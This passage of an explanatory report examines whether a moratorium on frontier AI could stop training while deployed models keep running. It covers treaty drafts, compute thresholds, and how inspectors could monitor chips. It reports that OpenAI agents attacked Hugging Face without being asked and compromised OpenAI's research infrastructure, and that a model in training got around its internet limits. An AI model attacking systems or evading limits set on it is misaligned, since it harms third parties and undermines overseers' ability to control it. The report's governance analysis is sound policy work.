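# Is a moratorium on frontier AI feasible, given the technology already deployed?

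## What would a moratorium stop, and why might it mean undoing what exists?

A moratorium on frontier AI would be a binding halt, temporary or indefinite, on developing AI models beyond a stated limit. Campaigners, researchers and some legislators have called for one since 2023, mostly because they fear that developers will build systems nobody can control. Opponents argue, among other things, that a halt would delay AI's benefits and might give rivals the lead. Another objection is that it is too late for a halt, because AI models, the chips that run them and the knowledge of how to build them have already spread around the world. On this view, a halt now would mean dismantling much of what exists. Whether that is true depends on what a moratorium would stop.

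### Models, training and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but no longer is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are services that run on frontier models. A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers (hundreds of billions in a large model) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Most frontier developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish them for anyone to download, and models released this way are called open-weight.

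Training is the computation that sets the weights. It begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts each next token (a fragment of text) in an enormous body of text, and all its weights are adjusted slightly after every batch to reduce the error. This is the most expensive and slowest stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) or by rewarding successful attempts at a task (reinforcement learning). They can do this many times on the same base model, which can improve a good deal without any new pre-training. A rule against "training" therefore has to specify which stage it covers. When Anthropic, the company behind Claude, announced in November 2026 that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks, it postponed the pre-training run but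 let smaller research continue.

Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or actions. It uses the same kind of arithmetic as training, but much less of it at a time. Both are measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, inference takes about two FLOP per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition, for a model that uses all its weights on every token. Training such a model takes about six, because it also involves working out how to adjust the weights, which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the prediction itself. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

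An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of these operations in parallel. The Nvidia H100 has a rated peak of roughly 10¹⁵ a second, and analysts measure other chips in "H100-equivalents". If a developer gets 40 per cent of that peak in practice, the training run above would occupy 16,000 H100s for a little over two months. A 1,000-token answer from the finished model would take the equivalent of two seconds on one H100. The same chips can do both jobs, although the training run uses as much computation as about 45 billion such answers.

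### Freeze, withdrawal and rollback

People who argue about "stopping AI" often have different measures in mind. Under a *freeze*, nobody makes more capable models, but existing ones stay in use. A *withdrawal* takes an existing model or product out of service. A withdrawal can be narrow, as in a 2026 case that Hahn mentions in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. The company still had the weights, so it could restore access whenever the order lapsed.

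A *rollback* returns deployed capability, in models or in hardware, to an earlier level. It is much harder than a withdrawal, because switching off one model does not lower the available capability if its users can switch to another just as good. To return to the capabilities of 2024, for example, a government would have to find and disable every copy of every better model, or remove enough hardware that nobody could run those models at scale.

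### The calls for a halt

The first call to attract wide attention came in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories, over a thousand at first and many thousands later, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The letter did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary written in reply, raised the difficulty of setting the limit, including which measure of size would count, who would do the measuring, and whether the ban would extend to research that made smaller systems more powerful.

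The superintelligence statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it. No such system was in use, so the prohibition as worded would not have affected any existing product.

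In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build more capable versions of itself without human help. Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, read it as a call for a worldwide pause in frontier development and complained that it lacked exit criteria. Anthropic had acknowledged that a credible pause needs agreed terms for what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but did not supply any.

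Anthropic's chief executive has since taken a different, or at least more guarded, position. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) took up the phrase of a July open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei asked for slower improvement in capabilities so that safety work could keep up, and proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, went further and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He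 did not argue there that a pause would require removing what people already use.

Others still want a full stop. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in the first week of December a group named Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The comparison fits in one respect, since that movement also asked for an end to new weapons before the removal of old ones. From the 2023 letter to this campaign, the demand has been for a freeze, so the rollback objection has to rest on what a freeze would need in order to work rather than on the wording of these appeals.

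### Where governments stand

As of early December 2026, no moratorium on frontier AI is in force. The closest thing the United States has to a national policy is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI), which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists the four layers of oversight the companies agreed to: technical controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It is voluntary and does not require anyone to stop training a model.

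Congress has not passed any of the stronger proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI bill comes closest to a freeze, since it would let officials limit the growth of capabilities or the inputs to development. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. AP reported that some lawmakers also want companies to keep a "kill switch" for use after a breach, which would apply to systems already running.

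Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It is still unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump remains president, and in November he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

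Governments are discussing AI, but not yet a halt. The United States and China agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Treasury Secretary said that when Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, which concerns how armed forces use AI and does not limit what anyone may develop. Beforehand, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, who thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

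### The rollback objection

The strongest version of the objection is that a moratorium could not stop AI capability from growing unless it also extended to models already in use, hardware already installed, and weights and knowledge already public.

Part of the alarm of 2026 concerns systems already in use. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to, and Amodei gives that incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. If present systems are dangerous enough to justify a halt, a halt that leaves them running would not remove that danger. Existing models also help to build their successors. OpenAI estimates that its agents do about three days of work for every day worked by its human researchers, according to 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk. A company under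 a training ban could use the same agents to find better methods, and have those methods ready when the ban ended or failed. Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days in which developers could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next one, except for safety work, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains. That would restrict one use of a model without switching it off, but it reflects how hard it is to separate use from development.

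The argument about hardware dates from the debate of 2023, when Brookings argued that nuclear agreements can be monitored because uranium and centrifuges are scarce, hard to handle and have few other uses. Data and computing power, by contrast, are easy to obtain and have an almost limitless range of permitted uses. An inspector who finds 16,000 H100s learns that their owner could train a large model, but not whether the owner is doing so. A limit on hardware may also weaken over time. 80,000 Hours compares a cap on computing power to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. Algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to reach a given capability each year, so a data centre too small to train a forbidden model now may be large enough in a few years. The objector concludes that a moratorium would require getting rid of existing chips.

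Even a government willing to do all this could not recall published weights or knowledge. Deleting the original model doesn't delete the copies people have downloaded, and no register shows who holds them. The methods are described in papers, and many thousands of engineers know them. Weights that a company keeps private may still leak. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make theft harder.

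These claims are stronger together. The objector says that a halt that spared the deployed models and chips would cause little disruption but soon fail, while one that removed them would take away things people rely on and still not eliminate the open weights. Removal would also be more disruptive now than in 2023, when Brookings worried chiefly about the benefits a moratorium would delay. By June 2026, Hahn could describe current AI as deeply embedded in how policymakers do research, analysts weigh evidence and regulators reason through technical questions, so a rollback would disrupt the offices that had to administer it.

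### The case that today's products would keep running

Luisa Rodriguez states the opposite view most plainly in an 80,000 Hours episode she presents. She says governments could stop companies from building anything more powerful tomorrow and the public could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as before, though many people who hear "slow down AI" imagine someone pulling the plug on ChatGPT. Businesses would keep finding new uses for present models, and she thinks the world is nowhere near exhausting what they can do.

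On this view, the objection is wrong about what a moratorium would have to stop. Training a frontier model is distinct from running one, and takes an enormous number of specialised chips working together in giant data centres. Brookings' remark that computing power is readily accessible is true of ordinary amounts, but much less true at that scale. A rule could cover those few large training runs without covering the billions of small computations that serve customers.

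One reason to keep existing models is that researchers need AI systems to study. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the models of the time about the dangers of stronger ones, whereas they can learn a lot from current models about what goes wrong. He is arguing for pacing rather than a halt, but the same reasoning applies to a moratorium meant to give researchers time to study AI systems.

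A freeze also doesn't require anyone to recall open weights. Its supporters can accept that published models will never be recalled and argue that they don't need to be, because they fall below the limit the freeze would set. That argument holds only while the limit stays above the models people can already run or could make by training those models further.

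## Would models already in use have to be switched off?

Most of the detailed proposals for a moratorium would leave today's models running. The fullest is a draft treaty that the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a non-profit that thinks building superintelligence with present methods would probably lead to catastrophe. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a halt that could last for decades, but would let people keep using the version of ChatGPT that existed when the treaty took effect.

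### What the MIRI draft bans and what it permits

The draft's main limits apply to training runs. A coalition of states led by the United States and China would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to open its code and data to review, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. The coalition's technical staff could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities. They could also make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform that much computation, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident.

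The treaty sets a tighter limit for models that predate it. Any further training of them counts as post-training, and no such run may exceed 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The weights of many are public. Scher and colleagues concluded that governments could not stop people from running these models but could stop anyone from altering them on a large scale. Changes that leave the weights alone, such as better prompts, don't count as training.

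They give several reasons for allowing inference. Existing AI services are useful, and the chips that run them have legitimate uses. Allowing inference also gives countries a reason to join, because a country that accepts inspection can keep using its AI chips, much as a state without nuclear weapons can keep its reactors if it lets international inspectors check them. It also simplifies inspection, since inspectors can detect the creation of a new model much more easily than the dangerous use of an old one.

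The paper also considers destroying existing chips and halting the production of new ones. That would lengthen the breakout time (how long a party would need to reach superintelligence after deciding to break the agreement), perhaps to a decade or more. The paper does not find the extra time clearly worth shutting off every AI chip, because it expects inspectors to be able to track the chips and check their use.

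This permission is conditional. If inspectors cannot confirm that a data centre is doing only permitted work, its owner must power down the AI chips, which could interrupt a service that runs a legal model. Scher and colleagues also suggest that treaty members could go further and bar non-member countries from using AI models over the internet. Either measure could cut users off from a model that no one has judged dangerous.

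### What other proposals would keep or remove

The rollback objection applies in full to an earlier draft treaty, Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which also set a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but applied it to more than training. States would have had to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of any system above the limit, with no exception for existing systems. GPT-4 was already in service and about 20 times over the limit, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw it and, because the ban covered possession, delete the weights. Anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model above the limit would have had to delete that too. Miotti expected annual reviews to lower the limit as algorithms improved, and each reduction would have extended the ban to more models in use.

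Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes much higher limits in *Keep the Future Human*. He would cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any model had used when he wrote. He would also cap a system's running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the peak rate of 100,000 H100s. Existing models would therefore have stayed legal.

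Aguirre does describe ways to turn off models already in use. Chips could require a constantly renewed licence to run a model, and a regulator could stop the model by withholding renewal. He would also make developers and operators liable, without proof of fault, for harm from systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous, which might persuade a company to withdraw a product before anyone ordered it to. He sees the difficulty of rolling back a capability once it has spread as a reason to stop early, before developers have built the systems he fears.

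Six months before the MIRI draft appeared, two members of the team behind it left open how to treat deployed models. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) described a halt on all dangerous AI activities, potentially including pre-training, post-training and deployment. They wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt, with several levels so that officials could stop some activities and allow others.

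Campaigners' demands are usually simpler. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) asks for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the same threshold the Future of Life Institute used in March 2023. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* also supports a pause on relevant improvements in computing hardware. Companies have since released many systems more powerful than GPT-4. As worded, the training pause would let them keep selling those systems but stop them from training new ones that are as good.

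| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Aguirre | Barnett and Scher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed models | Stay in use | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; safety rules from 10²¹ | Stay in use within the caps on total computation and speed | Possible halt, depending on the danger |
| Post-training | Ban on runs above 10²³ FLOP for existing models | No separate limit; models above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal anyway | Counts towards the 10²⁷ FLOP cap | Possible halt, depending on the danger |
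| Chips | Stay in use; inspectors monitor all but small clusters | Stay in use; states report large concentrations | Stay in use, with built-in controls | Governments locate and monitor them |
| Chip production | Continues under monitoring; output may be capped | No specific limit | Continues, with controls added to chips | Open question |
| Research | Ban or controls on work towards superintelligence or against verification | No separate ban; limits fall as algorithms improve | No general ban; caps may have to fall | Possible limits on publishing powerful methods |

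The effect on deployed models depends on what a proposal limits rather than how low it sets the limit, since Miotti and the MIRI team chose the same 10²⁴ FLOP. A limit on training runs applies only to training that happens after it takes effect, so officials can lower it without affecting finished models. A limit on possession and use also applies to everything already running.

### GPT-4 and Grok 4 under the draft

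GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 20 times the MIRI draft's ban threshold. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the threshold. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP at about 30 as of 2025, beginning with GPT-4. All of them could stay in service, but nobody could repeat the training runs that produced them.

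Developers could still modify the models on a small scale. The post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP is half of one per cent of what GPT-4 took, and a fiftieth of one per cent of what Grok 4 took. For a model with 400 billion weights, at six FLOP per weight per token, it allows training on

10²³ ÷ (6 × 4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁰ tokens,

or about 42 billion. A full pre-training run for such a model might use 15 trillion. A cluster of 16,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of its peak would use up the allowance in less than five hours.

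Forty-two billion tokens is still about 400,000 books' worth of text, at roughly 100,000 tokens per book, which is enough to teach a model about recent events or a new programming language. Reinforcement learning would probably achieve less with the same allowance, because the model has to generate many attempts at a task to learn from the successful ones. The limit applies to each run, and the draft's rules on training leave open whether successive runs on one model count toward the same limit. A developer might ask to do several in a row, although American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each one above 10²² FLOP.

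### How a frozen model ages

A model's weights do not wear out. GPT-4 could answer a question as well in ten years as it did in 2023 if someone kept suitable hardware running, and the MIRI draft lets manufacturers replace ageing chips. But its training data end at a certain date, so they don't cover later laws, scientific results or software versions. Its operator can supply current documents with each question, which doesn't change the weights, or fine-tune the model within the limit. It is less clear how far post-training and extra computation during inference can raise a model's underlying ability, and Barnett and Scher list both among their open research questions.

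Safeguards also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues point out that users can fairly easily write inputs that get round the restrictions on current models. During a moratorium, a company would have to keep patching the old model as people discovered more of these tricks, whereas normally it could build better defences into the next one.

Algorithmic progress could offset some of this ageing by letting developers train better models within the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run using R times less computation than an older one would match it after log R ÷ log 3 years of progress. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore match GPT-4 after about 2.7 years and Grok 4 after about 5.7.

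For GPT-4, that time has already passed. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about a seventh of GPT-4's computation, as near the state of the art in August 2025. By the same arithmetic, counting from Grok 4's release, a permitted model would match Grok 4 in early 2031. These dates are rough, because the threefold rate is an average and training computation is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Some inventions also bring much larger gains than the average year. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years' progress at the average rate.

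If a moratorium limited only the size of training runs, developers would soon replace the deployed models with permitted new ones, which would eventually become more capable than anything available when the moratorium began. The MIRI team wants to prevent this by restricting research into more efficient methods and letting officials lower the training limits. With efficiency tripling each year, officials would have to cut the limits to a tenth about every two years to keep capabilities from rising.

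The success of the research ban would therefore determine how quickly the deployed models became outdated. If the ban worked, users would keep their current models and see little improvement, while the arrival of better models would mean the halt was failing. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that progress in algorithms is significantly harder to restrain than access to computing power, because research is harder to monitor and prevent. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, thinks this could limit how long a halt would last.

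Ageing would matter little in a six-month pause, but some plans are for much longer. *A Narrow Path* sets out measures meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. After 20 years, a service still running on a 2026 model would depend heavily on small updates and on the documents its operator supplied with each question. That would be tolerable for translating a letter, but much less so for advising on tax law or writing software.

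### When a halt would reach models in use

Scher and colleagues accept that a ban on training would not be enough if developers had already trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm just by running, or one that could substantially automate AI development. The second kind of model could find more efficient algorithms that offset the restrictions on hardware. In either case, they write, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures than their draft contains.

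Barnett and Scher also warn that a model that is harmless as sold may become dangerous after a little fine-tuning. Governments would then have to monitor much smaller amounts of computation, and leaving the model available would be riskier than its ordinary behaviour suggested.

Controls on inference are more invasive than a training ban. To enforce a training ban, inspectors need to establish what kind of computation a data centre is doing, but to stop dangerous uses of a finished model, someone has to look at what people are asking it to do. A request for help with permitted software may involve the same kind of computation as a request for help with a forbidden training algorithm. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty, Scher acknowledged that it is difficult to tell benign AI activities from dangerous ones.

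Many AI companies already monitor use, for instance to catch people trying to make biological weapons. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether this monitoring is comprehensive. They expect verification to become harder and more expensive, perhaps impossible, as models improve. Under a treaty, rival governments would also have to trust the verification, and neither is likely to let the other read its officials' or companies' conversations with an AI system.

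Governments can control inference without switching a model off. Amodei's proposed waiting period, for instance, would restrict a single use. Governments could also require companies to refuse certain requests or check who their customers are, or they could limit how fast a model runs, as Aguirre suggests. The emergency plans in Miotti's treaty go as far as withdrawing access to a dangerous model through its application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. That works only if nobody outside the company has the model's weights.

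### Have the models of 2026 reached that point?

The MIRI draft rests on Scher and colleagues' judgement in August 2025 that existing models "don't obviously seem capable enough" to advance the creation of superintelligence substantially through inference. That judgement is harder to defend at the end of 2026. OpenAI estimates that its agents do about three days of work for each day a researcher works, which suggests that they already do much of the labour of AI research. Amodei's waiting period also makes sense only if a new model could speed up work on its successor. The July attack on Hugging Face is evidence that existing agents can also do direct harm, and a ban on further training would not have stopped them.

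It is unclear whether the draft's conditions for controlling inference have been met. The Hugging Face attack was serious, but it fell far short of the mass deaths or loss of human control that the MIRI team fears. The same agents might be able to do more damage than they did, so the incident does not settle whether they could cause catastrophic harm.

OpenAI's figure is the company's own estimate, and it measures work done rather than progress made. Three days of an agent's work may be worth less than three days of a researcher's. Even if they were equal, and labour were the only limit on research, the figure would imply only a fourfold speed-up. That is less than the fivefold boost to AI research that Barnett and Scher mention as one possible sign that a model is too capable to be allowed to spread. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Barnett and Scher treat how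 much research depends on it as an open question. If it depends heavily, limits on the use of chips would slow automated researchers as well as human ones.

On this evidence, the models of 2026 are closer to automating AI research than to causing a catastrophe by themselves. It is hard to tell whether they automate it "substantially", because the draft doesn't say how to measure that. A government that adopted the treaty now would still have good reason to add a rule against using existing models to develop more capable ones. The rule would be hard to enforce and would mainly affect AI developers, while most of their customers could keep using the models as before. Clear evidence that a particular model could cause a catastrophe would justify withdrawing it and any equally dangerous models, but weaker models could stay in use.

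## Can training stop while use goes on?

A freeze that leaves today's models in service works only if someone can tell training from use. This is fairly easy for pre-training, because a run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and serves no customers. Later stages of development look much more like ordinary use, and some ordinary use feeds back into development.

### Where training and use overlap

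Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because the model generates many attempts at a task, and software or another model scores them, before the developer adjusts the weights. Only the adjustment is training in the strict sense. Generating a token takes two FLOP per weight, and training on one takes six. Generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the computation if the model learns from every attempt, and 77 per cent (20 of every 26 FLOP) if it learns from one in ten. Its share of chip time is usually even higher, because chips work less efficiently when they produce tokens one after another.

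If a moratorium banned only adjusting the model, a developer could generate and score attempts throughout the halt and train on them afterwards. To prevent this, governments would have to stop developers from stockpiling scored attempts. But safety testers produce the same material when they set a model thousands of tasks and score its behaviour, and so does a customer who requests twenty versions of a program and keeps the one that passes its tests. A rule could allow both activities only by regulating what happens to the results, perhaps by requiring developers to delete them.

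In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. The older model answers questions as it would for any customer. The new model's training counts towards a limit on training runs, but it needs less computation because it has good answers to copy, so the limit restricts developers less than it seems to. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI progress, attributes much of China's progress to distilling American models and using American algorithms. A rule against distillation would have to forbid training on AI-generated text, and it would be hard to enforce because a company that sells answers can't see what the buyer does with them. It would also affect developers who use distillation to make small, cheap models for phones.

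Many companies let customers fine-tune a deployed model. A law firm might supply 10 million tokens of past contracts to teach the model its house style. For a model with 400 billion weights, that job takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷, or 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is about 17 hours on one H100. A ban on any change to the weights would end this business. The MIRI draft would allow it, since a job could be 400 times larger before it needed permission. But a size limit doesn't distinguish between training that teaches a house style and training that teaches a dangerous skill.

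The hardest case is an agent that does AI research as part of what looks like an ordinary programming job. Governments could forbid the use of models for AI research and require developers to train them to refuse it. But the techniques used in AI research also speed up weather forecasts and the analysis of medical scans, so a model that refused broadly would also turn down work from many people with no interest in building AI. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn, with some practice, to recognise AI research inside an AI company. That is less plausible across the more than two million businesses that, according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, use its products.

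The AI Futures Project also suggests a milder rule that would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. That would slow an industry that kept releasing models. Under a freeze, the rule would have no effect after nine months, because every existing model would be old enough. A freeze would need a fixed ceiling on the capability of models used for research, or a ban on using any model for research. Even a ban would slow research without ending it, because people still do much of the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

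### Restricting training, post-training and inference

Governments don't have to apply the same restrictions to training, post-training and inference. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat the abilities to restrict them as separate capacities, which authorities may need in different combinations.

Restricting training means preventing the development of new models, for instance with a threshold on computation. Restricting post-training means controlling changes to existing models, including customers' fine-tuning and most reinforcement learning. These changes can require little computation, so a government would rely more on controlling who holds the weights. Barnett and colleagues also list the option of building models that nobody can fine-tune to unlock dangerous abilities, but they judged in 2025 that no working prototype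 existed. Restricting inference means controlling what people do with finished models, to prevent misuse or to stop AI systems from automating AI research without oversight.

Distillation involves both inference and training, since an old model generates answers and a new model is trained on them. A government that could restrict only training would have to catch distillation when the new model is being trained.

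What a halt requires depends on what developers have already built. With the models of 2026, it would probably require some control over inference inside AI companies as well as over training.

### Reserving computing power for outside customers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that the US government could temporarily pause training by requiring AI companies to spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers. Any chips they could not use that way would stand idle. Auditors would not have to judge the purpose of an experiment, because companies could not run any. The group thinks the government could do this with almost no preparation, and regards it as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume.

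Customers might have more computing power at first if training stopped. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites a 2025 estimate that inference took 44 per cent of OpenAI's computing power. If all of that served customers and the share has not changed, switching the rest to inference for customers would give them 2.3 times as much.

Under the rule, companies could still store data for later training and make inference more efficient. Customers could also produce training data and pass it back to the company. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on anything they keep from serving customers. Companies would then lose a common way to find and correct a product's mistakes. The rule also would not stop customers from using the models for their own AI research, and it would not bind companies in other countries.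 The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted alone, China would catch up in about a year.

Taken literally, the rule would also leave researchers no computing power for safety work on existing models, though such work is one of the main reasons for keeping those models. It is unclear whether monitoring a model for dangerous behaviour would count as serving a customer, and monitoring can use a significant amount of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference it covers.

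A fuller version would reserve at least 70 per cent of computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then not have to separate safety research from work that makes models more capable, because a company that used the reserved chips to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

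That version would leave 5 per cent for improving models, which can still be a lot of computing power. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (the most common kind of AI chip) at the start of 2025. If all of them were H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak, 5 per cent of them could repeat GPT-4's training run in a little over three weeks. So the 70 and 25 per cent minimums would slow development, and only the 100 per cent rule would come close to halting it.

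### How inspectors could tell what the chips are doing

Within one country, auditors and information from staff may be enough to enforce a ban on training that still allows use. The AI Futures Project proposes giving auditors the same access as a privileged employee, so they could check a company's claims against its records. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if penalties were harsh. Rival governments are unlikely to trust each other's auditors that much, and would want evidence from the machines themselves.

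Heavy traffic between machines is one sign of training. In pre-training, thousands of chips have to combine their adjustments to the model's weights after every batch. For a model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes per adjustment, one full set is about 800 gigabytes. In inference, only the small group of chips that holds a copy of the model needs fast connections, and the data going in and out of that group is mostly text. A 1,000-token answer is about four kilobytes, which is 200 million times smaller than the set of adjustments. Inspectors could measure the traffic between groups of chips, or replace the fast links between groups with slow ones that can carry text but would make a large training run impractical. Traffic is a weaker sign of reinforcement learning, because so much of that is inference.

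Inspectors could also check whether the servers run the model the operator has declared. They would record a random sample of requests and answers, then repeat the requests on a machine they trust. If the results match, the declared model almost certainly produced the original answers. Small rounding differences between chips can alter an answer, so inspectors have to tolerate some mismatches, and the check becomes stronger as they find ways to tolerate fewer.

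Inspectors could also add up the computation that the recorded requests required and compare it with what the chips could have done in the same period. They could check memory in a similar way, to confirm that the declared model takes up as much as it should. Any computing capacity or memory left unaccounted for would need an explanation.

How accurate this bookkeeping must be depends on its purpose. If governments only want to slow a developer drastically, accounting for 95 per cent of its computation might be enough, since that would leave at most a twentieth of its chips for anything else. Enforcing a threshold as low as the MIRI draft's would require far more accuracy. About 80 H100s, working at 40 per cent of their peak for a year, perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and 80 chips are less than 0.02 per cent of a fleet of 500,000. Bookkeeping is unlikely to be that exact, so inspectors would have to combine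 it with traffic measurements and people on site. They would also need to know where the chips are.

Checking that training has stopped could expose customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that devices that record network traffic might threaten users' privacy, though it thinks technical measures could reduce the problem. It suggests using AI auditors, because their memories could be wiped after each inspection.

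The methods are at very different stages of development. Barnett and colleagues graded 35 measures in 2025. Fifteen, including data-centre monitoring, faced no technological obstacle. Eight lacked working prototypes, including monitoring through software or through security features built into chips. Inference-only chips fell between these two groups. They can run models but are impractical for training them, and they would make much of this inspection unnecessary.

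The high grade for data-centre monitoring covers switches that turn chips off, limits on the links between chips, and attempts to classify computation from outside. The grade seems reasonable for the switches and link limits but too high for classification, because researchers have built prototypes of only some of the checks, and apparently none is accurate enough to enforce a halt.

This matters for the rollback objection. The AI Futures Project thinks that if governments agreed to an international halt before the methods were ready, each country might have to shut down the large majority of its GPUs for a time. People would then lose access to existing models because no government could prove what its chips were doing, even though nobody had asked to ban the models.

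### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

This year's voluntary pauses give some evidence on whether training can stop while use goes on. Help Net Security reports that on 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and shut down a service it used for training. It also stopped inference in its research clusters wherever a frontier model could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. Some of this work resumed fairly quickly under tighter controls, but on 18 August a significant number of jobs involving Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, were still paused.

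OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Customers kept their service throughout the August pause. The company said in its newsletter that it had not paused all research, training or customer-facing products.

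The September pause was wider. On 20 September a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run, decided not to resume training that model, and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which they used tools, for example to run code or search the web.

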